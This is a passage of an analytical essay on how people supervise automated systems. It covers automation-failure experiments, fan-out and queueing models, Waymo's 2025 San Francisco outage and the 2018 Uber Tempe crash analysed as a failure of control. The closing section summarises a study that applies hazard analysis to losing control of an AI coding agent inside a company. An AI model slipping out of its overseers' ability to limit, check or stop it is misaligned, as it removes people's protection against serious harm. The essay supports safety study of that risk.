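All three averages differ significantly from zero, but the second and third rest on few experiments, which disagree with each other. In Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), one of the exceptions, situation awareness tended to rise with automation, and performance after a failure hardly changed. Rankings also discard the size of an effect, so a correlation of −1 could reflect a disaster or a delay of half a second.

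The researchers' most influential finding is that the trade-off was much stronger when automation went from analysing a situation to choosing the action. In the experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The researchers suggest that people who choose their own actions stay better informed. This is plausible and fits Endsley and Kiris's result, but the correlation deserves little weight because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Both came from the same Berlin research group, which included two of the people who wrote the meta-analysis.

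#### A test with nuclear operators

Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that designers of complex systems can therefore learn very little from the results. They selected the four experiments that used other participants and added one of their own. A related set of slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, adds a sixth. The table shows what happened in each experiment as automation increased.

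| Participants | Routine performance | Performance after a failure | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots, 2001 | Better | No figure | No figure |
| Air traffic controllers, 2005 | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Military personnel on a futuristic task, 2007 | No clear effect | No figure | No clear effect |
| Military personnel outside their own field, 2009 | Worse | No figure | No clear effect |
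| Nuclear staff, mostly engineers, 2002 | Better | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Licensed nuclear crews, 2002 | Not measured | No clear effect | Better |

The table is weaker evidence against the lumberjack effect than it looks. Half of the experiments have no figure for performance after a failure, and several had very few participants. One of the missing figures is for airline pilots, who did worse when an aid that usually helped them deal with ice building up on the aircraft gave wrong information. Onnasch and colleagues cite this experiment as an example of people doing worse when automation fails, but their meta-analysis has no figure for it because they counted only complete breakdowns.

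The experiment with licensed crews has caused most of the argument. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, analysed how eight crews of three used a computerised procedure system in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The system guided them through a test of the plant's pressure-relief valves. Its four versions ranged from leaving all the steps to the crew to carrying out many of them automatically. In each scenario a relief valve stuck open, as one had at Three Mile Island, and the crew could stop the leak by closing another valve. Further faults then made the stuck valve more dangerous.

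More automation did not significantly affect how quickly or how well the crews responded. Their measured situation awareness rose as automation increased, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment had tested a fault in the plant, a failed valve, rather than a failure of the procedure system, which kept working. A system that helps people manage faults might well be more useful during a fault if it does more. They thought a proper test would have made the procedure system break down or give wrong instructions.

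They also objected to the measure of awareness. At the end of each scenario, operators rated how important plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. But knowing that a valve matters is different from knowing whether it is open. An operator at Three Mile Island could have rated the relief valve as very important and still believed it was shut. This objection seems right to me as a matter of definition, and it greatly weakens the finding that awareness improved.

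The crews' own opinions also support the critics. According to the slides, operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties with the more automated versions. Jamieson and Skraaning give this little weight, because the operators were unfamiliar with the system and may simply have disliked it. But people who feel they are losing track may be noticing a real problem that a comparison of response times across only eight crews is too small to detect.

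In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the complaint about sample size by adding data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. They estimated that the larger analysis had a statistical power of 94%, which is the chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. They still found no effect on response time or performance. A large effect in this setting is therefore unlikely, though a small one remains possible.

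Endsley has since objected that a valve stuck open in every scenario, so the crews could hardly have been surprised by it after the first one. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the solution was far from obvious and that some crews never found it. If so, the task did not become too easy, but a crew can struggle even with a fault it expects. If the first failure does the most damage, an experiment that repeats the failure will tend to underestimate that damage.

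#### What counts as a failure?

In many laboratory experiments, automation failure means that the automation stops or makes random mistakes. Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, use three aviation incidents to argue that this definition is too narrow. The Air France 447 and 737 MAX accidents support their argument. In both cases, the computers responded to bad sensor readings as they were programmed to, so the narrow definition would exclude accidents that matter to airlines.

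Even Endsley, who defends the lumberjack effect, agrees that a fault in the underlying plant is a fair test. Wickens and colleagues are right that the nuclear experiment did not test what happens when the procedure system itself gives wrong instructions. But their preferred test covers only some of the failures operators face, and designers need to know about the others too.

Automation is also hard to measure on a single scale. In a 1998 simulator study described in the slides, experts had classified realistic nuclear scenarios as involving high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to check this by counting how often, and for how long, automatic devices were active. Different ways of counting gave different answers, and almost any classification was possible. Several airlines had a similar difficulty. They first told pilots to use fixed levels of automation, then found that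 pilots could combine the autopilot, the automatic thrust control and other functions in ways that couldn't be ranked from low to high. They changed their policies to let pilots choose a suitable combination.

The evidence supports the claim that people who have let a machine choose the action can be slow or mistaken when they suddenly have to choose for themselves. Endsley and Kiris's experiment, the airline pilots who received wrong advice and several of the pooled experiments all support this. The nuclear experiment shows that trained crews can avoid these problems in at least one kind of fault, when the automation supporting them still works. The evidence does not support a general law that each increase in automation makes failures worse.

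Experiments on students remain useful for some questions. Research at a US nuclear regulator's test facility, described in *Novices as models of expert operators*, found that students could stand in for experts in identifying safety concerns related to workload. They are much less likely to be able to stand in for experts in recovering from a failure, which depends on knowing the plant. A company deciding how much to automate would learn more from testing its own operators on its own system, with a failure they don't expect. It should also be careful about generalising from the nuclear crews, who had colleagues, written procedures and several minutes to work on the fault, none of which a driver on a motorway has.

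## How many automated systems can one person supervise?

In the nuclear experiments, three people looked after one plant. Many companies instead want one person to look after many machines, because this saves far more labour. The number of machines one person can supervise depends on how often the machines need help, how long the help takes, and whether several need it at once.

In 1956, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer in the study of control systems, published the *law of requisite variety*, which applies to every controller, human or mechanical. Under this law, a controller needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances that demand different ones. A heater that can only switch on and off can warm a cold room but can't cool a hot one. Suppose there are *D* possible disturbances and *R* possible responses, and no single response produces the same outcome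 for two different disturbances. The controller then can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below *D*/*R*. With 12 disturbances and four responses, at least three outcomes remain possible, even if only one is acceptable.

Under Ashby's law, the number of different responses an operator needs to supervise several machines depends on whether the machines affect each other. Suppose each of six vehicles can be in any of five conditions, and each condition needs a different response. If the vehicles don't affect each other, the operator can deal with them one at a time and needs only five responses. If they do, the right response for one vehicle may depend on the condition of the others, and the six vehicles can be in 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations of conditions. The law doesn't account for time, and an operator who knows the right response to everything may still be too busy to give it.

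### The fan-out formula

Roboticists call the number of robots that one person can effectively control the *fan-out*. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the usual formula:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

*Neglect time* is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. *Interaction time* is how long a person then needs to get it working acceptably again. If each robot can work alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help, the operator can help five others before the first needs attention again. The *fan-out*, or number of robots one person can supervise, is therefore 10/2 + 1 = 6.

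If each robot needs 2 minutes of attention in every 12, an operator with six robots never has a free moment. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying under that limit would allow only four robots in this example. In an experiment with 42 US Navy personnel, who redirected 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight, performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16.

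The formula also assumes that help arrives as soon as a robot needs it. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add *waiting time*:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

The fan-out in the example falls from 6 to about 4 if each robot waits one minute, and to 3 if each waits three minutes. Robots wait either because the operator is helping another robot or because the operator hasn't noticed that they need help. The revised formula treats both kinds of waiting alike, which is questionable. Time is lost when nobody has noticed a problem, but while a robot waits in a queue, the operator is helping another one, so the formula partly counts the same minutes twice.

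Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays in a simulation. Twelve people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four drones on a mission against enemy air defences. The drones flew themselves, but people had to change the drones' plans when something unexpected happened, seven times in one half-hour session and 13 times in the other. Failure to notice a problem accounted for 63% of the waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. Including the waiting times reduced the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how the computer helped.

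The smallest reduction came with the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Another version, meant to prevent overload, warned operators about busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. Operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed help immediately.

These percentages are rough because only three people used each version. Everyone supervised exactly four drones, so nobody tested the predicted capacities with more or fewer. When someone did nothing about a problem and wasn't busy with anything else, the researchers inferred that the person hadn't noticed it, but the person could have been silently working out what to do.

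### Does the formula work?

In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood tested a closely related formula by giving people more robots than they could use. Groups of eight competed for prizes to find ten targets in a simulated maze, with 18 robots per person. The simplest robots stopped at any obstacle, others bounced off obstacles, and the most capable planned a route around those they could detect. Olsen and Wood measured fan-out as the average number of robots moving at any moment.

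| Type of robot | Average number active, many obstacles | Average number active, fewer obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a route | 5.1 | 9.1 |

Even in the best case, people racing for money kept only half of their robots busy. Better robots and an easier maze both helped a great deal, so a fan-out measured in one environment may be badly wrong in another.

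All three types of robot had the same controls, so under the formula each robot should have taken about the same effort to instruct. Olsen and Wood could not measure this effort directly because most of it happens in the operator's head. Instead, they calculated it by dividing the average time a robot stayed active by the fan-out. The results were nearly equal for the three types, which supports the formula's basic proportions, although it is weaker evidence than a test that measured effort separately.

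The agreement did not hold in other conditions. Faster robots needed attention more often, and people kept fewer of them active. For the simplest robots, the calculated effort per robot rose by about a fifth at the highest speed, when people could not keep even one moving all the time. For the robots that bounced off obstacles, it fell by about 28% between the slowest speed and the fastest. Olsen and Wood suggest this fall happened because people with fewer active robots spend less time deciding which needs help and remembering what it was doing. A designer who times people with only two robots and puts the result into the formula may therefore overestimate how many they can handle.

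Models can also overestimate fan-out by ignoring how much operators trust their robots. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by sending a robot towards a random goal and seeing how long it kept going, but people in the experiments interrupted robots much sooner because they could see a dead end coming or didn't trust the robot to get round an obstacle. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) therefore separate how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can. Operators will interrupt a robot needlessly if they trust it too little, and may leave it stuck if they trust it too much. The paper found that the two most common models both overestimate fan-out, and that actual fan-out should fall further below the robots' potential as the gap between the two times grows.

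### What happens when requests form a queue

The formula uses average times, but requests for help don't arrive at regular intervals. Suppose each vehicle in a fleet asks for help once an hour and each request takes 2 minutes on average. The fan-out formula would allow 60/2 + 1 = 31 vehicles. In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random, the time each takes also varies at random, and one operator answers them in order. The average delay, including the help itself, is

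1 / (*μ* − *λ*),

where *μ* is the number of requests the operator can answer per minute and *λ* is the number that arrive. The operator can answer 0.5 a minute. Twenty vehicles send 0.33 a minute, so the average delay is 1/(0.5 − 0.33…) = 6 minutes.

| Vehicles | How busy the operator is | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 3 minutes |
| 20 | 67% | 6 minutes |
| 25 | 83% | 12 minutes |
| 28 | 93% | 30 minutes |
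| 29 | 97% | 1 hour |
| 30 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Going from 10 vehicles to 20 adds 3 minutes to the delay, but going from 28 to 29 adds half an hour. Random requests sometimes come in clusters, and the operator can't use a quiet spell to answer them in advance. An operator with a nearly full workload has no spare time to catch up. This may be one reason for the 70% threshold, although people also tire and make mistakes in ways the model doesn't include.

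Companies can avoid much of this delay by letting operators share a queue. If ten operators each handled 28 vehicles separately, the average delay would be 30 minutes. If they shared all 280 vehicles, it would be a little over 4 minutes, because a request would wait only when all ten were busy. However, the operator who answered a request would know nothing about that vehicle beforehand.

Sharing works because the vehicles usually need help at different times. If each of 20 vehicles requested help three times an hour, requests would arrive twice as fast as one operator could answer them. In the model the queue would grow forever, but a vehicle that has stopped to wait doesn't make another request, so the queue would actually stop growing when about half of the fleet was standing still. A bigger pool would do no better if the surge affected every vehicle in it.

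### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. According to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), more than 1,500 driverless cars belonging to Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars got in the way of the emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters, including some on their way to the substation.

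Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the delays to cars waiting for human confirmation. The company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a junction where everyone must stop and take turns, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in a "concentrated spike" that created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when it was starting out, and says they worked well in smaller power cuts.

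This matches the model's main result, that a system can work well for years while requests are independent and fail when they have a common cause. But it is only a loose test, because Waymo did not publish the number of requests, how long each took, or how many people were answering. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. The two accounts are compatible, because a company cannot prevent every power cut but can work out beforehand what will happen if most of its cars request help at once.

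Waymo has since reported, in *Advice, not control* (2026), that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per person. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that half of the assistants are in the United States and half in the Philippines. The 70 include a team that deals with collisions and the emergency services, so fewer are free to answer ordinary questions, but not every car in the fleet is necessarily on the road at once.

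If each request took 2 minutes, 70 people working without a pause could answer 2,100 an hour, or about 353,000 a week. Waymo provides more than 400,000 rides a week, so they could keep up only if cars requested help less than once per ride on average. They could handle more requests if each took less time. This staffing could be ample on a normal day. But if 1,500 cars requested help at once, the last would wait about 43 minutes, even if all 70 people handled nothing else. The actual requests were more spread out, and the staffing may have been different in December, so this example illustrates the problem rather than reconstructing what happened.

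Pony.ai, a Chinese competitor, had earlier reported one assistant for up to 20 vehicles. In *PONY Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), the company said it was confident of reaching 30 by the end of that year. The two companies' ratios aren't directly comparable because Pony.ai describes its assistants as monitoring vehicles, whereas Waymo's don't watch the cars continuously. Waymo's assistants respond to requests from the cars with advice that the driving software can reject. An assistant who only responds to requests can serve more cars but is unlikely to notice a mistake if the car hasn't requested help.

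The most important missing number is how often the cars signal for help. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) reports that seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox, refused to disclose it. Without that number, nobody outside a company can tell whether a person supervising 43 cars has a lot of spare capacity or almost none. A ratio that looks alarming could reflect cars that rarely need help.

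Markey's office also criticises the time that signals take to travel between a car and its assistant, which averages 150 milliseconds for Waymo's American staff and 250 for those abroad. That delay could matter if an assistant is responding to a moving hazard, but it had little to do with the backlog in San Francisco, where the harmful delays were thousands of times longer. Tesla's assistants, unlike Waymo's, can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. This might free a car when advice cannot, but driving it out of a junction would presumably take longer than answering a question, so each person could serve fewer cars.

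Some of the stalled cars were blocking other Waymo cars. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for technology law, someone may have to move particular cars before others can get out, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately. The right instruction for one car depended on where the others were, which is the problem of combinations that follows from Ashby's law. Answering individual questions faster might therefore not have cleared the street.

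It makes sense for a single car to stop and request help when it cannot resolve a situation. This resembles Bainbridge's advice that a system should shut itself down when doing so is simple and causes little disruption, but hundreds of cars stopping on the same streets is highly disruptive. The surge also delayed answers on the hotline that police and firefighters used to reach Waymo. City officials said the company took almost an hour to respond in one case.

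Waymo responded mainly by reducing the need for help. It gave its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", and set up a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. Fewer requests should shorten the queue more reliably than a few extra staff would, but fewer confirmation checks also give the assistants fewer chances to catch mistakes. Whether the change makes the cars safer depends on how often the assistants had been correcting them, and Waymo gave no figure for that. Missy Cummings, who led the 2008 drone study, told Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance.

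### One person and many AI agents

A programmer with several coding agents faces a similar calculation. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define the share of a person's time that one robot takes as

interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time).

If an agent works alone for 30 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of attention, it takes a quarter of the programmer's time. Three such agents take three-quarters, which is past the 70% threshold, and four take all of it.

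Agents that can work alone for longer don't necessarily let one person supervise more of them. Anthropic has found that its coding agent, Claude Code, is handling more complex and more valuable tasks. Suppose a better agent works for four hours instead of 30 minutes but produces eight times as much code, which takes 80 minutes to review. Neglect time and interaction time have both grown eightfold, so the fan-out is still four. To supervise more agents, the programmer must review each piece of work faster, and the calculated fan-out rises whether the work is easier to check or they check it less carefully.

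Writing instructions also takes time. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that can work alone for long periods if its user describes the task in formal logic. Writing the description might take so long that the robot takes up more of the user's attention overall. Detailed specifications for coding agents involve the same trade-off, although a programmer who can reuse a specification benefits more from writing it.

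Requests from agents are also rarely as quick to answer as a robotaxi's request for help at a dark junction. The programmer has to remember what the agent was doing, read what it has done since and work out whether the problem lies in the latest step or an earlier one. Olsen and Wood count the first of these, switching context, as part of interaction time. Switching context probably takes up a larger share of that time when the tasks are long and different from each other, so ten agents doing the same simple job are easier to supervise than ten doing unrelated ones.

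The formula fits least well when an agent needs help but doesn't ask. Olsen and Wood's robots stopped when they could make no more progress, so an operator could see that they needed help. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can approach its target quickly while heading into a dead end. A coding agent can similarly spend hours building on a mistaken design. Its useful neglect time ends when it makes the mistake, but it doesn't add a request to the operator's queue. In the drone simulation, most of the waiting came from problems the operators hadn't noticed, although each operator had only four vehicles, all visible on one map.

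Agents that work on the same program are not independent either. One agent may change code that another relies on, and a fault in a shared service or an ambiguous instruction can stop or mislead all of them at once. A programmer can reduce these conflicts by giving each agent a separate part of the program, but somebody still has to check that the parts work together. Four parts form six pairs that could conflict, and eight parts form 28, so doubling the number of agents can more than quadruple this checking.

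## How should an accident with an automated system be explained?

After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo pointed to a surge of requests for help, while Philip Koopman pointed to the company's management. Many things have to go wrong before an accident happens, so people often disagree about which to call the cause, and they tend to fix only what they pick.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo travelling at 39 mph hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was testing its own driving software, which was controlling the car, and a safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked up about a second before the impact.

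### Error, defences, complexity and culture

The simplest approach is to look for a human error, meaning something a person did or failed to do that led to the accident. The usual remedies are to discipline the person, retrain them or replace them with a machine. The NTSB told a US Senate committee that most of the country's 36,560 road deaths in 2018 "can be directly linked to human error". Figures like this show how often people make mistakes before a crash, but not why they make them or whether someone else in the same position would have done better.

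Investigators also know the outcome, which makes errors look more obvious than they were at the time. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this *hindsight bias* in 1975 by giving people accounts of unfamiliar historical events. Those who learned the outcome rated it as more likely than people who didn't, even when he asked them to ignore what they had learned.

Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice-chairman, called the Tempe crash "predictable and avoidable". Asking what people knew before the crash helps guard against hindsight bias. Uber had trained its drivers to watch for people crossing in the middle of a block, and in the year before the crash it had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules. Those facts support Landsberg's claim, but it would be much harder to show that anyone could have predicted exactly how the software would misclassify Herzberg.

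The British psychologist James Reason shifted attention from the last person involved to the whole set of defences. In his *Swiss cheese model*, each defence is a slice with holes, and harm gets through when the holes line up. Operators open some holes by making mistakes, while designers and managers leave others that may go unnoticed for years. Investigators who use the model look for these older weaknesses and recommend fixing them or adding more defences.

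Counting defences can be misleading. If three defences each miss one danger in ten and fail independently, only one danger in 1,000 gets past all of them, but as many as one in ten can if the same circumstances defeat all three. Uber's defences were far from independent, because several of them relied on the driver watching the road.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), prompted largely by Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that a system that is both *interactively complex* and *tightly coupled* will eventually have an accident, whatever its operators do. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. It is tightly coupled if one event quickly leads to the next, leaving little opportunity for anyone to step in. Perrow argued that extra safety devices may not help, because they add complexity.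 He recommended making such systems simpler or less tightly coupled, and abandoning those, such as nuclear power, whose accidents would be catastrophic and whose design nobody could improve enough.

But "eventually" covers a wide range of risks. If each of 100 plants has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident every year, the chance of at least one accident in 50 years is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%. If the yearly chance is 1 in 1,000, it is over 99%. In Perrow's theory, an accident is inevitable in both cases, but the difference would matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to build the plants. The theory also fits Tempe poorly. The last seconds were tightly coupled, but we don't need an obscure interaction to explain why the car hit a pedestrian when its software couldn't recognise her and its driver wasn't looking.

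Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, asked instead why some dangerous operations have so few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity companies. These *high-reliability organisations* rehearse constantly, treat small lapses as warnings and let the people closest to a problem make decisions, so even a junior sailor can stop a landing on a carrier. Other organisations are advised to adopt the same habits, several of which Uber lacked. Its self-driving division had no safety department, and managers usually reviewed video of a driver only after someone had reported a problem.

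But the researchers chose organisations with good records, so they couldn't tell how many others had the same habits and still had accidents. Carrier crews also repeat the same operations thousands of times, whereas a company testing new software keeps changing what it needs to learn about. Good habits also don't make a bad design safe, because software can reliably do the wrong thing.

### The Tempe crash as a failure of control

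Uber's driving system reported no sensor or system failure on the night of the crash. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks this is typical of modern accidents. She told the trade magazine *Control* that they increasingly happen "even though nothing failed". *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (Leveson, 2004) argues that older methods, which look for chains of failures, cannot easily include human decisions, software errors and organisational problems.

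Her alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which she describes most fully in her book *Engineering a Safer World*, treats safety as a problem of control. A complex system has many controllers, from software to regulators, that are supposed to keep it within safe limits. Each controller acts on something, receives feedback about it and relies on a *process model*, its picture of what it controls. A human operator's process model is part of their mental model. Investigators look for *unsafe control actions*, including failures to act, and for the flawed process models behind them. They then recommend changes to the controls and the feedback.

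The NTSB did not use STAMP, but its report contains most of what such an analysis needs. The software was at the bottom of the control structure. It steered, accelerated and braked using feedback from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The safety driver could override the software at any moment by braking or steering. She could see the road, a tablet that showed the route, and occasional alerts. Uber controlled both the software and the driver. It designed the software, trained the driver, set her rules and could watch her through a camera in the cabin. The state of Arizona was above Uber and decided who could test cars on its roads. Arizona didn't require an application or safety statement, so Uber hadn't sent one.

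The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its process model of her kept changing.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and stationary |
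| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was walking across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber's designers had also made no allowance for pedestrians who intend to cross the road outside a crosswalk.

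The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had included this pause so that false alarms would not cause violent manoeuvres, and expected the driver to deal with a real emergency. But the software did not alert her when the pause began. When the pause ended, the software could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not programmed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg.

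The late recognition of the danger and the limit on braking probably mattered at least as much as the pause. When the pause began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 43 mph. Uber had limited how quickly the software could increase the braking. By a rough calculation, braking immediately within that limit would still have left the car doing about 30 mph or more when it reached her. With the quicker build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, it would have been doing a little over 20 mph.

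The next table lists the unsafe control actions at every level. The NTSB documents the actions, but some of the beliefs in the table are inferences from what people did.

| Controller | Unsafe control action | Flawed process model |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Did not slow down for Herzberg in time | She was a vehicle, a bicycle or a stationary object |
| Software | Held back the brakes for a second, then alerted the driver too late | The danger might be false, and the driver was watching |
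| Safety driver | Did not brake before the impact, and steered only 0.02 seconds before it | The road was clear, or the car would cope |
| Uber | Disabled Volvo's own emergency braking | The driver would make up for it |
| Uber | Replaced two operators with one | A new tablet made the work simple enough for one person |
| Uber | Rarely checked the cabin video | Drivers were obeying the phone ban |
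| Arizona | Allowed tests without reviewing a safety plan | A person in the car was protection enough |

The driver had looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. On her previous lap, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, and nothing had happened. She had completed the route 73 times, and that experience had repeatedly given her reason to think looking away was safe.

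The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. That seems right, but the driver would have had little time to spare. Uber expected drivers to step in only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the software misclassified something. The tablet did not show how the software was classifying Herzberg. Even an attentive driver might have spent part of those seconds waiting to see whether the car would brake.

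Uber disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own software was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritize conflicting commands. But this removed a valuable safeguard. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its system avoided hitting her in 17 of them. In the other three, it cut the speed at impact to less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse. Uber and Volvo solved the radar and braking problems within nine months of the crash.

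A second operator used to sit beside the driver in Uber's cars and record unusual events on a laptop. In autumn 2017 Uber gave this work to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including Cruise, used two people. A second operator in Uber's car could also have spotted Herzberg, and the driver would have felt awkward watching television beside a colleague.

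Less than three weeks before the crash, Arizona had issued new rules that required companies testing cars with nobody inside to send the state a written statement that they met certain basic safety conditions. Companies that kept a person in the car didn't have to send one. Arizona thus treated the presence of a human as a substitute for checking whether that human could do the job. The state suspended Uber's tests after the crash, but when the NTSB reported in November 2019, other companies could still test there in the same way.

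### What "inattentive driver" leaves out

The NTSB gave the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the Tempe crash, and listed Uber's poor management of safety and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors. Uber had already tried to get better drivers, the remedy people will choose if they remember only the probable cause. It had dismissed nine of the 18 drivers it caught breaking the phone rules and retrained the other nine, but did not start regular checks on its other drivers. The driver in the crash had received an award for her performance in late 2017.

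Uber's changes after the crash addressed much more than the driver's character. The company put a second person back in the car, installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. The software now keeps an object's history when its classification changes. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. This result is encouraging, but Uber's engineers already knew which crash the software had to avoid.

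One weakness of STAMP is that it doesn't make clear where the analysis should stop. An analyst could also include the federal regulator, which made safety reports voluntary, or the city of Tempe, which had laid what looked like a brick path across the central reservation and put up signs telling people not to cross there. The method also doesn't measure how much each controller contributed, so a long list of unsafe actions can make a minor omission look as important as disabling the brakes. Hindsight can also bias the whole list, as it can the search for one person to blame.

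### Can the driver still be at fault?

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to an operator who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish finds this pattern in news coverage of Three Mile Island and Air France 447, and in early reactions to the Tempe crash. Soon after the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber "would likely not be at fault", and did not rule out charges against the driver.

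Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s a computerised radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians had little way of knowing anything was wrong, and that investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the story became public. This suggests that operators are most likely to be blamed when an accident is public from the start and they appear to have had a chance to prevent it.

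The Tempe driver does not fit neatly into the idea of a moral crumple zone, because she had control over the car and could have stopped it by braking. She had a clear view of Herzberg, and Uber prohibited drivers from using phones. The Lion Air pilots were in a much weaker position to intervene, because they did not know that MCAS existed. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, but she objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and seldom the designer's.

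Imagining a different driver helps separate the driver's role from Uber's. A conscientious driver would probably have saved Herzberg, so this driver's conduct helps explain her death. But Uber had 40 test cars and 254 drivers in Tempe, and with so many long, uneventful shifts, somebody was likely to look away at the wrong moment. Uber's decisions explain why such a lapse could be fatal. Blaming Uber more need not reduce the driver's blame.

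Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. A court has to decide whether a particular defendant broke the law, which is a narrower question than how to prevent another death.

### Looking for hazards before an accident

*Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) applies the ideas behind STAMP to accidents that haven't happened yet. Analysts begin by listing the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure. For each control action, they ask four questions:

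- Could it be dangerous not to take the action?
- Could it be dangerous to take it?
- Could it come too early, too late or in the wrong order?
- Could it stop too soon or go on too long?

Finally, they look for circumstances that could cause each unsafe action or prevent a safe one from working. If Uber had asked what could make a safety driver brake too late, the answers would have included phones and the lack of an alert when the one-second pause began.

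Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, apply STPA to a generic AI company whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. They say the company has lost control when people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the changes AI makes to the company's internal systems in time to prevent serious harm. Their control structure consists of a safety team, an engineer, the agent and the company's code.

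The researchers identified 22 unsafe control actions, including the safety team shutting down the agent only after it has produced something harmful. An AI model then generated about 250 scenarios that could lead to such actions. The researchers checked these and then had the model sort them into about 30 types, although their published list has 35.

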